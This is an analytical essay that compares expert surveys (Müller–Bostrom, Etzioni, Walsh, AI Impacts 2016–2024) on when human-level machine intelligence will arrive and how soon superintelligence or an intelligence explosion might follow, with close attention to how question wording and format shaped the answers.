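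The arithmetic depends slightly on where the 25 years begin. The pooled median for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040, which is 27 years after the last group received the Müller–Bostrom questionnaire but only 24 years after the Etzioni poll. Counting from the date of each survey gives the result that Dafoe and Russell describe. By calendar year, though, at least half of the pooled respondents put an even chance of HLMI before 2041, 25 years after the Etzioni poll. The TOP100 group's median was 2050, so Dafoe and Russell's reasoning holds for that group either way.

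A typical respondent to the Müller–Bostrom survey would most naturally have ticked "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll, as most Fellows did. The survey's pooled medians were a 10% chance of HLMI by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075, with a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI and 75% within thirty. Someone who held all of these views, and spread the probability evenly between the stated points, would give superintelligence a chance of about 17% by March 2041 and at least 68% (0.9 × 0.75) by 2105.

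So the surveys are consistent on this point, but the test was easy to pass. One answer covered every date from 2041 onward, so a respondent who expected superintelligence in 2060 would have chosen the same answer as one who expected it in 2600. Dafoe and Russell's reasoning also implies only that more than half of the Fellows would choose that answer or "never". The actual share, 92.5%, could mean that the Fellows were about as cautious as the earlier respondents or far more so.

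The 20 Fellows who said "never" are harder to reconcile with the earlier Müller–Bostrom survey. Dafoe and Russell compare only the 67.5% with that survey, and their article reflects the "never" answers only indirectly, by giving a figure of 75% that leaves them out. In the Müller–Bostrom survey, 7 of the 170 respondents, or 4%, chose "never" when asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing. If the 20 Fellows chose "never" because they did not believe in HLMI, then disbelief was about six times as common among the Fellows polled as in the earlier survey, and the two results disagree.

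If the Fellows accepted HLMI but thought that machines would never go far beyond human ability, the conflict disappears. Müller and Bostrom's question about the gap stopped at thirty years and had no "never" option, but the TOP100 group's median probability for that period was only 50%. A respondent who thought HLMI nearly certain and gave superintelligence a 50% chance of following within thirty years would still have to divide the other 50% between later dates and "never". Someone who assigned most of it to later dates would tick "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll, but someone who assigned all of it to "never" would be almost evenly split, and a little doubt about HLMI would lead them to tick "never". Since up to half of the TOP100 respondents gave figures below 50%, a quarter of a similar group could easily have ticked "never". On this reading, those 20 Fellows rejected an intelligence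 explosion outright, which makes them the most relevant respondents in the poll, and Dafoe and Russell's claim of agreement holds.

The difference between the definitions allows a third explanation. A Fellow might expect machines to greatly surpass everyone in most professions, yet doubt that any machine will have more wisdom and better social skills than the best humans. That Fellow could consistently give a high answer to Müller and Bostrom's gap question and choose "never" in Etzioni's poll. Etzioni did not ask the Fellows for their reasons in a way that would distinguish these explanations. It is therefore safe to say that the surveys agree for the 54 Fellows who chose "more than 25 years", but this remains unproven for the 20 who chose "never".

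The Future of Humanity Institute announced that Dafoe and Russell had also prepared a more detailed comparison and found the two sets of results similar. Walsh, who took no side in the dispute, thought the results looked similar if one treats Etzioni's question as equivalent to asking when there will be a 90% chance that HLMI exists. On that basis the "never" answers are closer, with 16% in the Müller–Bostrom survey and 25% in the poll. But this requires reading "when do you think" as "when are you nearly sure", and superintelligence as HLMI. Walsh thought it very difficult to conclude much from such an ambiguous question with such broad answers.

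### Etzioni's response and a later test

Etzioni's published response was short and conciliatory. He listed three points on which he thought he agreed with Dafoe and Russell, and wrote of their remaining differences that "time will tell". First, he said they should all avoid personal attacks, and he apologised for quoting the Fellow who had compared Bostrom to Trump. He had already apologised to Bostrom by email, and Bostrom had accepted. Second, he said scientists should judge statements about the risk of AI by data, and that his article had offered unique data. Third, he thought the media had misrepresented what Bostrom's work implied, though a White House report on AI had eased his concern about this.

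Etzioni did not answer the objections to his inference, which concerned the missing question on threat, Russell's answer and the choice of 25 years as the horizon. His appeal to data is fair when it comes to dates. The poll added something new because it reached 80 senior researchers, almost three times as many as had answered in TOP100, and allowed them to say that superintelligence would never come. But it provided no data about risk, which was the subject of the sentence in which he praised it.

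Etzioni's original hunch, that AI researchers in general expected slower progress than the Müller–Bostrom survey suggested, did not depend on any of this. Walsh tested it more directly in January and February 2017, using Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI and asking about the same three probabilities. The 200 authors from two leading AI conferences who answered gave 2061 as their median year for a 50% chance of HLMI, and 101 robotics experts gave 2065. Both dates are more than twenty years later than the earlier survey's pooled median of 2040 and more than ten years later than its TOP100 median. Walsh also invited readers of an article about a poker-playing program to take part. Most of them were probably not experts, and their median was 2039, almost the same as the earlier pooled median.

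Walsh's results support Etzioni on dates much better than Etzioni's own poll does, because Walsh kept the wording of the question nearly the same and surveyed different people. But Walsh asked only about HLMI, so his results have no bearing on what would follow it.

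## The 2016 AI Impacts survey: three questions about an explosion

AI Impacts had already asked researchers directly about an intelligence explosion, in a survey that ran from 3 May to 28 June 2016, starting about two months after the Etzioni poll. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) describe the survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They invited researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the leading machine learning conferences. Allan Dafoe, who later wrote the reply to Etzioni with Stuart Russell, was one of the paper's five authors.

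### How the survey worked

Grace and colleagues developed the questions by interviewing machine-learning researchers. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* reproduces the online questionnaire, which had seven parts. Its opening page described a study of progress in AI that would take about 12 minutes. The page did not mention superintelligence or danger, whereas Müller and Bostrom had included the title of Bostrom's book in their letter. AI Impacts sent $250 to every tenth person who completed the survey, an average of $25 each.

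To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave each person a random subset of the questions. After the questions about dates, the second part had three questions about an intelligence explosion. The first was a gap question about superintelligence, answered by 214 people (213 for its two-year part). The second, about whether technology in general would speed up, was answered by 225, and the third, about whether one argument for an explosion was correct, by 232. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives these numbers.

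Those numbers add up to 671 answers from 352 people, or nearly two each, which is about what one would expect if each person had received two of the three questions at random. Many people must have answered more than one, because AI Impacts calculated correlations between their answers. It left out any answers to a slightly different version of the speed-up question that a few people may have seen in an initial round.

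In the explosion questions, HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible rather than what people would adopt. Müller and Bostrom had required only that a machine do most professions as well as a typical person, so AI Impacts' respondents were imagining what would follow a much greater achievement.

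### The gap question

Respondents assumed that HLMI will exist at some point and estimated the chance of machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years and within thirty years of that point. The median estimate was 10% for two years and 50% for thirty. The interquartile range for two years was 1% to 25%, so a quarter of the respondents put the chance at 1% or less.

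The Müller–Bostrom survey had also found a pooled median of 10% for two years and a TOP100 median of 50% for thirty years. But AI Impacts used a different starting point and a different end point, so the match may be partly a coincidence.

The question also set an unusual threshold for superintelligence. It defined "vastly better" in brackets as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper", so a machine could qualify on price alone. Suppose that in 2060 machines do the work of every profession slightly better than people for 95% of the wage, and that in 2080 machines do it for 1%. The 2080 machines would count as superintelligence under this question even if they were no more capable than those of 2060.

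Respondents read elsewhere in the questionnaire that the cost of computing hardware had fallen by a factor of 20 in ten years. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 1.8 in two years and 8,000 in thirty. Someone who expected the trend to continue and took the bracket literally would have had good reason to give a low probability for two years and one close to 100% for thirty. The thirty-year median was only 50%, so many respondents must have read the question or reasoned differently. They may have been thinking mainly of ability, doubted that the trend would last, or had in mind costs that cheaper chips would not reduce, such as the motors in a robot. Grace and colleagues left price out of their 2017 summary of the question, which described AI performing vastly better than humans in all tasks.

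The word "all" makes the condition harder to meet than Müller and Bostrom's "most professions". A respondent could expect machines to far surpass human scientists within months and still give a low probability here if they thought machines might remain only slightly better than people at nursing.

### The speed-up question

Respondents to the speed-up question also had to assume HLMI. They estimated the chance that machine intelligence would make the rate of global technological improvement "dramatically increase (e.g. by a factor of ten)". The median estimate was 20% within two years of HLMI (interquartile range 5% to 50%) and 80% within thirty years.

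With a tenfold increase, a decade's worth of ordinary technological change would happen in one year. AI Impacts did not specify how to measure technological improvement, so one respondent might have thought about economic growth and another about the number of inventions. The factor of ten was only an example, so a respondent who considered a fivefold increase dramatic could have counted that too.

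To become ten times faster in two years, progress would have to more than triple its pace each year, while over thirty years the pace would need to rise by only 8% a year. Many people would not call the slower change an explosion, although Grace and colleagues (in the 2024 paper) label the answers for both periods "explosive progress". The typical respondent, who gave the thirty-year outcome an 80% chance, expected HLMI to transform technology within a generation, though not necessarily in a sudden jump.

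### The argument question

The third question came closest to Good's feedback loop. It presented an argument, attributed to "some people", that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. According to the argument, in less than five years this loop "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster". Respondents rated how likely the argument was to be broadly correct by choosing one of five answers.

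| Answer | Share of respondents | Approximate number of people | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 28 | 90% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 39 | 70% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 21% | 49 | 50% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 56 | 30% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 60 | 10% |

Answers covered the whole scale. Grace and colleagues give the median answer as "about even chance", and wrote in 2024 that a majority of respondents had chosen that answer or a higher one in every survey since 2016. The margin in 2016 was tiny. Rounded to whole percentages, half of the respondents chose one of the top three answers and half chose one of the bottom two, so the median would have been "unlikely" if a few people had answered differently.

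If everyone's opinion was at the midpoint of their category, the average would be 0.12 × 90 + 0.17 × 70 + 0.21 × 50 + 0.24 × 30 + 0.26 × 10, or 43%. The true average could be anywhere from about 34%, if everyone was at the bottom of their category, to 53%, if everyone was at the top.

A separate set of questions gives a rough idea of how strong respondents thought one part of the loop would be. AI Impacts asked 71 people how much less AI progress there would have been over the previous decade with half the researcher effort. The median answer was 30% less. If progress always responded to effort this way, each doubling of effort would make progress about 1.43 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would then take about six and a half doublings, or nearly 90 times as much research effort.

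No government could train that many extra scientists in five years. If machines could do the research, though, people could multiply the effort by running more copies, which is why the argument begins with AI systems doing nearly all of it. Those copies would need computers to run on. The median respondent to the hardware question thought AI would have made only half as much progress over the decade if the cost of computing had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20. The calculation extrapolates a long way from an answer about halving, and it concerns progress in AI, not technology as a whole. When AI Impacts repeated these questions in 2023, so many people answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspected misunderstandings. Still, the 2016 medians give both sides some support, suggesting that enough machine researchers could achieve a tenfold speed-up but that a shortage of hardware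 could hold it back.

### Why the argument got 43% and the speed-up 20%

The answers to the argument and speed-up questions appear to conflict. Respondents gave the argument for a tenfold speed-up within five years an average probability of 43%, but their median probability for a dramatic speed-up within two years of HLMI was 20%.

Part of the difference comes from comparing a mean with a median. For the speed-up question, a quarter of the answers were between 0% and 5%, a quarter between 5% and 20%, a quarter between 20% and 50%, and a quarter between 50% and 100%. If the answers were spread evenly within each range, the mean would be about 31%. However they were spread, it could not be higher than 44%. The two means are probably about 12 points apart. The medians are further apart, at 20% for the speed-up question and around 40% for the argument question, on the border between "unlikely"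 and "about even".

The length of the period could account for much of the remaining difference. Someone who gave a dramatic speed-up a 20% chance within two years and an 80% chance within thirty would put the chance within five years somewhere in between. Spreading the added probability evenly between those dates gives 26%. If the yearly risk instead stayed as high through the fifth year as it was in the first two, the figure would be 43%, almost the same as the average for the argument. The answers don't show which figure is closer to what respondents believed.

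The speed-up question and the argument also had different starting points. The speed-up question counted from when HLMI became feasible, even if nobody was using it, while the argument assumed that AI systems already did nearly all research and development. Laboratories might need several years after HLMI to buy the machines, reorganise and hand over the work. A respondent who expected this could think a speed-up within two years unlikely and still accept the argument. The forecasts give some sign that respondents separated the two events. The typical person asked directly about HLMI gave it an even chance within 40 years, while the typical person in another group, asked about particular occupations, gave 50 years for automating the job of AI researcher. AI Impacts defined HLMI as covering every task, so this one job could not be harder to automate, and the wording probably caused at least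 some of the difference.

The five years in the argument start when the loop starts running, which could be long after HLMI or, if machines took over research before they could do every other job, before it. Grace and colleagues blurred this distinction in 2024, when they described the argument question as being about progress becoming ten times faster within five years of HLMI.

This means one person can consistently hold all the typical views. Suppose Tomas imagines 100 equally likely futures that contain HLMI. In 20 of them, technology becomes ten times faster within two years. In another 23, nothing dramatic happens for a decade or so, and then the loop starts and produces a tenfold speed-up in four years. In 37, the pace rises tenfold within thirty years, but so gradually that no five-year period stands out. In the last 20, it does not rise that much in thirty years. Tomas would answer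 the speed-up question with 20% for two years and 80% for thirty. If he counted the argument as correct in the first two groups, where the loop works as quickly as the argument requires, he would give it a 43% chance of being correct.

A respondent might also have given the argument a much higher figure than the speed-up, because the argument was about what the loop "could" do, while the speed-up question was about what will happen. A person can be nearly certain that something could happen and think it has only a one in five chance of happening. The phrase "broadly correct" has a similar effect, since someone who accepted that AI would accelerate research but doubted the factor of ten might have chosen "about even" because they thought the argument was half right. However, the argument required a speed-up of more than ten times, while the speed-up question only gave ten as an example, which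 should have made the argument somewhat harder to accept.

A less plausible explanation is that the argument question went to more credulous people. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, and groups of more than 200 would rarely differ by 12 points or more by chance. If only 352 people took part, at least 105 must have answered both questions. In 2023 each participant received only one of the three questions, so the groups did not overlap, and a difference of the same size appeared again.

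I don't expect any one of these explanations to be enough. AI Impacts could have tested the effect of the wording by giving half of the respondents an argument ending in "will" and the other half one ending in "could", with the same time limit and starting point, but it did not run this experiment. Without such a comparison, nobody can say how much each difference contributed.

### Faster technology without superintelligence

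For the thirty years after HLMI, the median answer was 80% to the speed-up question and 50% to the gap question. Someone who gave both answers would have to assign at least a 30% chance to technology advancing dramatically faster without any machine being vastly better than people at all professions.

Such a world could arise if people ran millions of machine researchers that were barely smarter than human ones. A single profession could also be enough to violate the gap question's condition, while the speed-up question concerned the overall pace of technology, which a few exceptions would hardly affect.

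A respondent who gave the two-year medians, and who thought that superintelligence would always bring a speed-up, would assign 10% to both, 10% to a speed-up alone and 80% to neither. Over thirty years, the figures would be 50%, 30% and 20%. The medians come from groups that only partly overlapped, so perhaps few individuals held exactly this combination of views.

The 30% becomes harder to defend the earlier the speed-up comes. If technological progress became ten times faster ten years after HLMI, the remaining twenty years would bring two centuries of progress at the old rate. Machines that had just overtaken people at the start of that period would have the equivalent of those two centuries to improve and become cheaper. A respondent who doubted that they would become vastly better would need a reason, such as a natural limit to how well anyone can do certain jobs. For example, a machine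 that drives a bus without ever having an accident is better than a careful human driver, but perhaps not vastly better. The 30% would be easier to defend if the speed-up came gradually and reached a factor of ten only near the end of the thirty years.

### "Possible but improbable"

In 2017 Grace and colleagues summed up these results by writing that researchers see explosive progress in AI after HLMI as "possible but improbable". They cited the two-year medians of 10% and 20%. The thirty-year speed-up figure and the answers about the argument appear only in a supplementary table.

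The phrase fits the gap question's two-year answers well. Three quarters of the respondents gave superintelligence a chance of 25% or less, and more than half gave it at least some chance. The phrase fits the two-year speed-up answers less well. The median answer of 20% does make a dramatic speed-up improbable, but a quarter of the respondents put the chance at 50% or more.

The original phrase does not fit the answers to the argument question, which "contested" would describe better. About half of the respondents gave the argument roughly an even chance or better, and 29% thought it likely or quite likely to be correct. The phrase does refer to progress in AI, while the argument's conclusion is about technology in general, and people may accept what a loop could do without expecting it to happen. Still, of the three questions, only this one described the feedback loop that Good had in mind.

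The phrase also can't describe the thirty-year estimates, which had medians of 50% and 80%. Whether this counts against the phrase depends on whether a change that takes three decades is explosive.

Respondents' complaints about public debate were consistent with their answers to the argument question. AI Impacts asked some of them to name the most important misunderstandings behind people's concerns about AI, and 74 did. Only 5 mentioned the expectation of sudden or surprising events, while 13 thought people underestimated the distance to general AI at the current rate of progress and 10 thought people overestimated the state of the art in some other way. Others may have considered sudden change unlikely without counting the expectation of it among the most important misunderstandings.

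The 2017 paper's main text gave the impression that researchers doubted an explosion. A later summary from AI Impacts, *2022 AI expert survey results* (Stein-Perlman, 2022), used much the same numbers but gave the impression that they half expected one. It reposted Katja Grace's first report on a repeat of the survey, which included the "about even chance" for the argument and the thirty-year medians, by then 60% for superintelligence and 80% for a speed-up. It left out the two-year medians, which had not changed since the first survey.

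Grace and colleagues gave a better description in 2024, writing that the median participant did not expect something like a rapid acceleration from an intelligence explosion, but "did give substantial credence to it". This fits both the two-year answers and the divided opinion about the argument.

### The repeats of 2022, 2023 and 2024

AI Impacts has run the survey four times. In 2022 it invited a random half of the authors who had published at NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) or ICML the year before. In October 2023 it added authors from four other venues, and 2,778 people took part. But the number who answered each explosion question fell to about 300, because each person was asked at most one of them. AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026.

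The table shows the median answers, with the number of respondents in brackets. The last row shows the year by which the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | 10% (213) | 10% (371) | 10% (281) | – |
| Superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | 50% (214) | 60% (371) | 60% (282) | – |
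| Dramatic speed-up within 2 years of HLMI | 20% (225) | 20% (339) | 20% (298) | – |
| Dramatic speed-up within 30 years of HLMI | 80% (225) | 80% (339) | 80% (297) | – |
| Explosion argument broadly correct | 41–60% (232) | 41–60% (386) | 41–60% (299) | – |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |

The dashes are there because Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account of the fourth survey, covers the HLMI date and the risk questions but not the explosion questions. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

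From 2016 to 2023, four of the five medians did not change, and the fifth rose from 50% to 60%. That rise may overstate the change in opinion, because people tend to answer in round numbers, and a median can then jump from 50% to 60% when only a few respondents change their answers. For example, if 49 of 100 respondents answer 50% and 51 answer 60%, the median is 60%, but it falls to 50% if two of the 51 switch to 50%.

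The full distribution of answers to the argument question, which could have shifted without moving the median, also hardly changed. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 9% of respondents thought the argument quite likely to be correct, 20% likely, 24% about even, 24% unlikely and 23% quite unlikely. The top two categories again add up to 29%, and the average calculated from the category midpoints is 44%, compared with 43% in 2016. The share answering "quite unlikely" fell by three percentage points, which is well within what chance could produce in samples of this size.

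Stein-Perlman described the 2022 respondents as mostly new, and the 2023 survey drew on a wider range of conferences. Where Grace and colleagues checked, the 2023 participants who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar opinions to the rest, so the wider range probably did not hide a change in opinion.

Researchers' expectations about when HLMI would arrive changed much more than their expectations about what would follow it. Between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the year by which they gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved 13 years earlier. By the end of 2024 it had moved another five years earlier.

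Respondents may have been right to change their dates for HLMI but keep their answers about the period afterwards, because progress in current systems may be good evidence about the first and poor evidence about the second. Or they may have had no settled opinion about that period and chosen figures such as 10%, 20% and 80% because these seemed suitably cautious or confident. Either reason could explain why new groups of people gave the same medians each time. The 2023 results are slight evidence that respondents paid some attention to the question, because their answers differed clearly between two years and thirty, and between superintelligence and faster technology, even though each person saw only one of the questions.

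Answers about the gap between HLMI and superintelligence were nearly the same in 2016 and 2023, but the 2023 survey gave earlier dates for HLMI, which implies earlier dates for superintelligence. As with the Müller–Bostrom survey, we can multiply the chance of HLMI by the chance of superintelligence within thirty years of it. This gives at least a 25% chance of superintelligence by 2091 on the 2016 figures and at least a 30% chance by 2077 on the 2023 figures.

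## How the wording shaped the answers

Opinions about the gap hardly changed when AI Impacts repeated its survey, but the repeats don't show whether different wording would have produced different numbers. Comparing the surveys' definitions gives better evidence on that, as do the wording experiments AI Impacts included in its questions about dates.

### Where each gap starts and ends

| Survey | Starting point (HLMI) | End point (superintelligence) |
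|---|---|---|
| Müller–Bostrom survey | A machine can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person | A machine greatly surpasses every human in most professions |
| 2016 AI Impacts survey | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Machines are vastly more capable or vastly cheaper than humans at all professions |
| Etzioni poll | None, because it asked only for a date | An intellect is much smarter than the best human brains at almost everything |

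Müller and Bostrom also tried to avoid loaded terms when they defined HLMI. They based the definition on what a machine can do, since it is unclear what intelligence is or whether it can be measured on a single scale. They left out the phrase "human-level" because they found it elusive and expected it to provoke resistance. One expert still wrote back that they could not say what a "typical human" is, but Müller and Bostrom persuaded this person to answer.

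They later had doubts about the word "most", which could mean most professions or the professions that most working people do. A machine that could drive, clean, sell and do office work might be able to do the jobs of a large share of workers but still fail at most professions, because many are uncommon ones such as glassblowing and piano tuning.

AI Impacts started from this definition and made it stricter. Grace (2017) explains in *Some survey results!* that the team feared people had taken the earlier definition to mean a fairly low level of performance. Müller and Bostrom had not meant to set a very low standard, since they thought a machine that met their definition could very likely pass a Turing test.

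### One respondent, two gaps

Suppose Ingrid, an invented researcher, is certain about when machines will reach each level.

| Year | What machines can do |
|---|---|
| 2040 | Most professions as well as a typical person |
| 2050 | Most professions far better than any human |
| 2058 | Every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| 2059 | All professions vastly better or vastly more cheaply than humans |
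| 2065 | Almost everything much better than the best human brains |

In the Müller–Bostrom survey, Ingrid's gap runs from 2040 to 2050, so she answers 0% for superintelligence within two years and 100% within thirty. In the AI Impacts survey, it runs from 2058 to 2059, so she answers 100% to both parts. Her answers make her look like a firm sceptic about a fast takeoff in the first survey and a firm believer in the second, although her views are the same in both.

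The stricter starting point causes the difference. Machines improve greatly between 2040 and 2058. Under Müller and Bostrom's question, part of that improvement is progress beyond HLMI, while under AI Impacts' question all of it is progress towards HLMI. For any fixed end point, a later start leaves a shorter gap, or even a negative one. Ingrid's machines meet Müller and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence eight years before they meet AI Impacts' definition of HLMI.

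AI Impacts also moved the end point from "most professions" to "all professions", which has the opposite effect. If Ingrid thought that machines would not be vastly better or cheaper at childcare until 2095, her gap under the AI Impacts definitions would grow from one year to 37, and she would answer 0% to both parts. Her answers to Müller and Bostrom would stay the same. Which survey should produce the higher probabilities therefore depends on how far respondents expect the last few professions to lag behind the rest.

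The two changes in definition make it hard to interpret the close match between the TOP100 group, whose medians were 5% for two years and 50% for thirty, and the authors surveyed in 2016, whose medians were 10% and 50%. The changes may have cancelled each other out. Or the 2016 authors may have been more doubtful about rapid progress than the TOP100 group, and the later starting point hid their doubts by making the question easier. Respondents may also not have read the definitions closely, and instead estimated how long it would take to get from roughly human ability to something far beyond it.

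The dates people gave for HLMI offer some evidence of how closely they read the definitions. A stricter definition should produce later dates, as Grace and colleagues point out, and when AI Impacts asked in the same format as Müller and Bostrom, the researchers surveyed in 2016 did give a later median year for an even chance of HLMI, 2057 compared with 2050 for the TOP100 group. But the experts Walsh surveyed in 2017 gave later dates still, although he used Müller and Bostrom's easier definition. Different people answered, so this is not a clean test, but a careful reading of the definitions would suggest earlier dates in Walsh's survey than in the 2016 one. Grace and colleagues describe Walsh's question as almost identical to theirs, and I suspect many respondents treated it that way too.

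### Four ways to ask for a date

AI Impacts randomly assigned people different wordings of its date questions. It asked some about HLMI and others about "full automation of labour", when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of each group gave the number of years until the chance that the event had happened reached 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probabilities format). The other half gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 50 years (the fixed-years format).

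The table shows some of the median answers that AI Impacts published.

| Event | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10, 20 and 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 15, 40, 100 | 1%, 10%, 30% (at 40 years) |
| Full automation of labour | 50, 90, 200 | 0%, 0.01%, 3% |
| Automation of the job of AI researcher | 25, 50, 100 | 0%, 1%, 10% |
| Automation of truck driving | 5, 10, 20 | 50%, 75%, 95% |

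The last HLMI figure is for 40 years because of a typing error in the questionnaire. AI Impacts kept the error in later surveys so the results would stay comparable.

HLMI covers every task, so it can't arrive before machines can do every occupation. Yet the typical respondent asked about HLMI gave it an even chance within 40 years, while the typical respondent asked about full automation gave that an even chance within 90 years. The median probability at twenty years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation. In both question formats, respondents expected even the single job of AI researcher to be automated later than HLMI would arrive.

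People asked about full automation first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated, and gave a date for that too, before answering the question about all occupations. Thinking of a hard case may have made them more cautious, whereas someone asked about "every task" may picture a generally capable machine without considering individual tasks.

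Even so, considering a hard case did not make their answers consistent. The median for an even chance of automating the late occupation they had named was 100 years, ten years later than the median for all occupations. Automating all occupations includes automating that one, so at least some people must have contradicted themselves within a minute or two, unless skipped questions account for the difference.

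In their later paper on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, Grace and colleagues report that the difference between HLMI and full automation exceeded sixty years in all three surveys, and they do not know why. They suggest two possible causes: the sequence of jobs, and the fact that only the HLMI questions included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. They also allow that respondents may not see tasks and occupations as closely connected, in which case part of the difference would be a real difference in opinion about two events. It is hard to see what opinion could justify putting HLMI first, though, because AI Impacts' definition of HLMI includes everything that workers do.

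AI Impacts also tried a more indirect method that the economist Robin Hanson had used. It asked people how long they had worked in their area of AI and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If an area had covered a fifth of the distance in ten years, it would need another forty at the same speed. In 2023 the median of these projections was 19 years, compared with 24 years for an even chance of HLMI and 93 for full automation. Each projection covered only the person's own area, so it should be somewhat shorter than a forecast for everything, but that can't explain the gap of more than seventy years between the projections and the figure for full automation.

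### Years or probabilities

Answers also depended on whether the question asked for a year or a probability, although the two formats are logically equivalent. When AI Impacts asked for the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance, the median answer was 40 years away, but when it asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years, the median was 30%. The gap was larger for the job of AI researcher, where the typical answer was 50 years for an even chance in the first format and a 10% chance within 50 years in the second.

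For truck driving, both groups put an even chance at ten years. The format seems to matter more when people have less idea of how the event would come about, although four rows of a table are not enough to establish that. The 2023 answers on HLMI also fit this pattern, since people given fixed years put an even chance at 34 years and people given fixed probabilities put it at 17.

After allowing for region, gender, seniority and citations, the 2016 paper estimates that the fixed-probabilities format reduced the forecast number of years until HLMI by about 29% on average, with a margin of error from 1% to 49%. Grace and colleagues had already seen differences between the formats in pilot studies, some of which used paid online workers, so the effect is not limited to AI researchers. They also cite earlier work on eliciting forecasts by Tidwell, Wallsten and Moore and by Wallsten and colleagues,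 which found differences between the formats too. None of this work made clear which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues averaged the two.

### What this means for the gap question

The 2016 survey gave everyone who answered a gap question the same wording and the same two periods, and the Müller–Bostrom survey did the same with its respondents. The results therefore can't show how much the wording of these questions mattered. Answers to the date questions suggest that it could have mattered a good deal, and give some hints about which way it might have shifted the answers.

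The gap question uses the fixed-years format, asking for the chance of superintelligence within two and thirty years of HLMI. In the date questions, this format made events seem further away. If the same happened here, the median answer to a question such as "How many years after HLMI will there be an even chance of superintelligence?" would have been shorter than the thirty years implied by the 2016 result. But the two formats produced similar answers about truck driving, and answers about a two-year gap might behave more like short forecasts than long ones.

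The phrase "all professions" could have a similar effect. AI Impacts' gap question starts with tasks and ends with professions. Respondents to the date questions put the automation of all occupations much later than HLMI, even though machines only had to be better than people, not vastly better. Anyone who thought the same way when answering the gap question would expect a long gap between HLMI and superintelligence, even though the definition of HLMI already covered part of it. Müller and Bostrom used professions at both ends, so their question avoids the mismatch.

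The question format also affects any estimate that combines the date of HLMI with the gap between HLMI and superintelligence. In 2016, the median estimate of the chance that superintelligence would arrive within 30 years of HLMI was 50%. If HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years, as researchers said in one format, the chance of superintelligence within 70 years is at least 25%. That minimum falls to 15% using the 30% chance of HLMI they gave in the other format.

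AI Impacts could easily have tested the effect of wording by asking half of its 214 respondents for probabilities and the other half for years, or by asking half of them, before they answered, to name a profession that would be hard for machines. With about 107 people in each half, the test would have missed a small effect, but probably not one as large as those in the date questions. Splitting the respondents would also have left fewer answers to each version of a question.

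### Round numbers and anchors

Respondents to the Müller–Bostrom survey could choose any whole percentage, but all eight group medians for the gap question are multiples of five, so people evidently answered in coarser steps than the survey allowed. The TOP100 group's 5% and the 2016 authors' 10% are only one such step apart, and TOP100 had only 29 answers, so it would be unwise to conclude that the 2016 authors thought a fast takeoff twice as likely.

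The thirty-year median was 50% both in TOP100 and in 2016, but an answer of 50% is ambiguous. A respondent may have weighed the reasons on both sides and found them equal, but many people would also write 50% if they had no idea. The surveys included no question about how sure people were of their estimates, so the results don't show which of the two an answer meant.

People's answers can also shift towards numbers they have just seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. On Müller and Bostrom's form, the gap question came directly below the question about dates, which included the figures 10%, 50% and 90%. The overall two-year median was 10%, and the thirty-year medians were 50% for TOP100 and 90% for AGI. This match suggests anchoring, but people often choose these numbers anyway, and the other groups' thirty-year medians were 60% and 55%.

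The 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys make it possible to check whether the earlier question influenced answers to the gap question. Each participant received one format throughout, so only about half of those who went on to the gap question had seen the 10%, 50% and 90% figures. Because the formats were assigned at random, a difference between the two halves' answers to the gap question would be evidence of such an influence. Grace and colleagues have made the anonymised data public, so anyone could make this comparison.

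The two periods may also act as anchors. A respondent who sees "two years" and "thirty years" side by side is likely to give a low number and then a much higher one, if only to show they noticed the difference. Someone who saw only "thirty years" might give a lower figure than someone who had first answered 10% for two years. Müller and Bostrom do not explain why they chose these periods, and AI Impacts kept them.

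### When 10% might mean something smaller

Many people find it hard to express small chances as percentages. Grace and colleagues describe an extreme case from a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, who asked college graduates about the risk of AI causing an existential catastrophe. Some first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the ordinary way.

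If AI researchers behaved like this, a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI might fall to almost nothing after they had thought about lightning. In her 2017 post, Grace wondered whether the median researcher's 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome came from "misuse of small probabilities or something". She argued against this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, her 2025 reply to critics. Someone whose real estimate is one in a million but who feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1% rather than 5%. Many respondents also gave figures well above 5%, and it would be odd if 5% meant "almost zero" while 20% meant 20%. Finally, people who had thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI gave similar or slightly higher numbers than those who had not.

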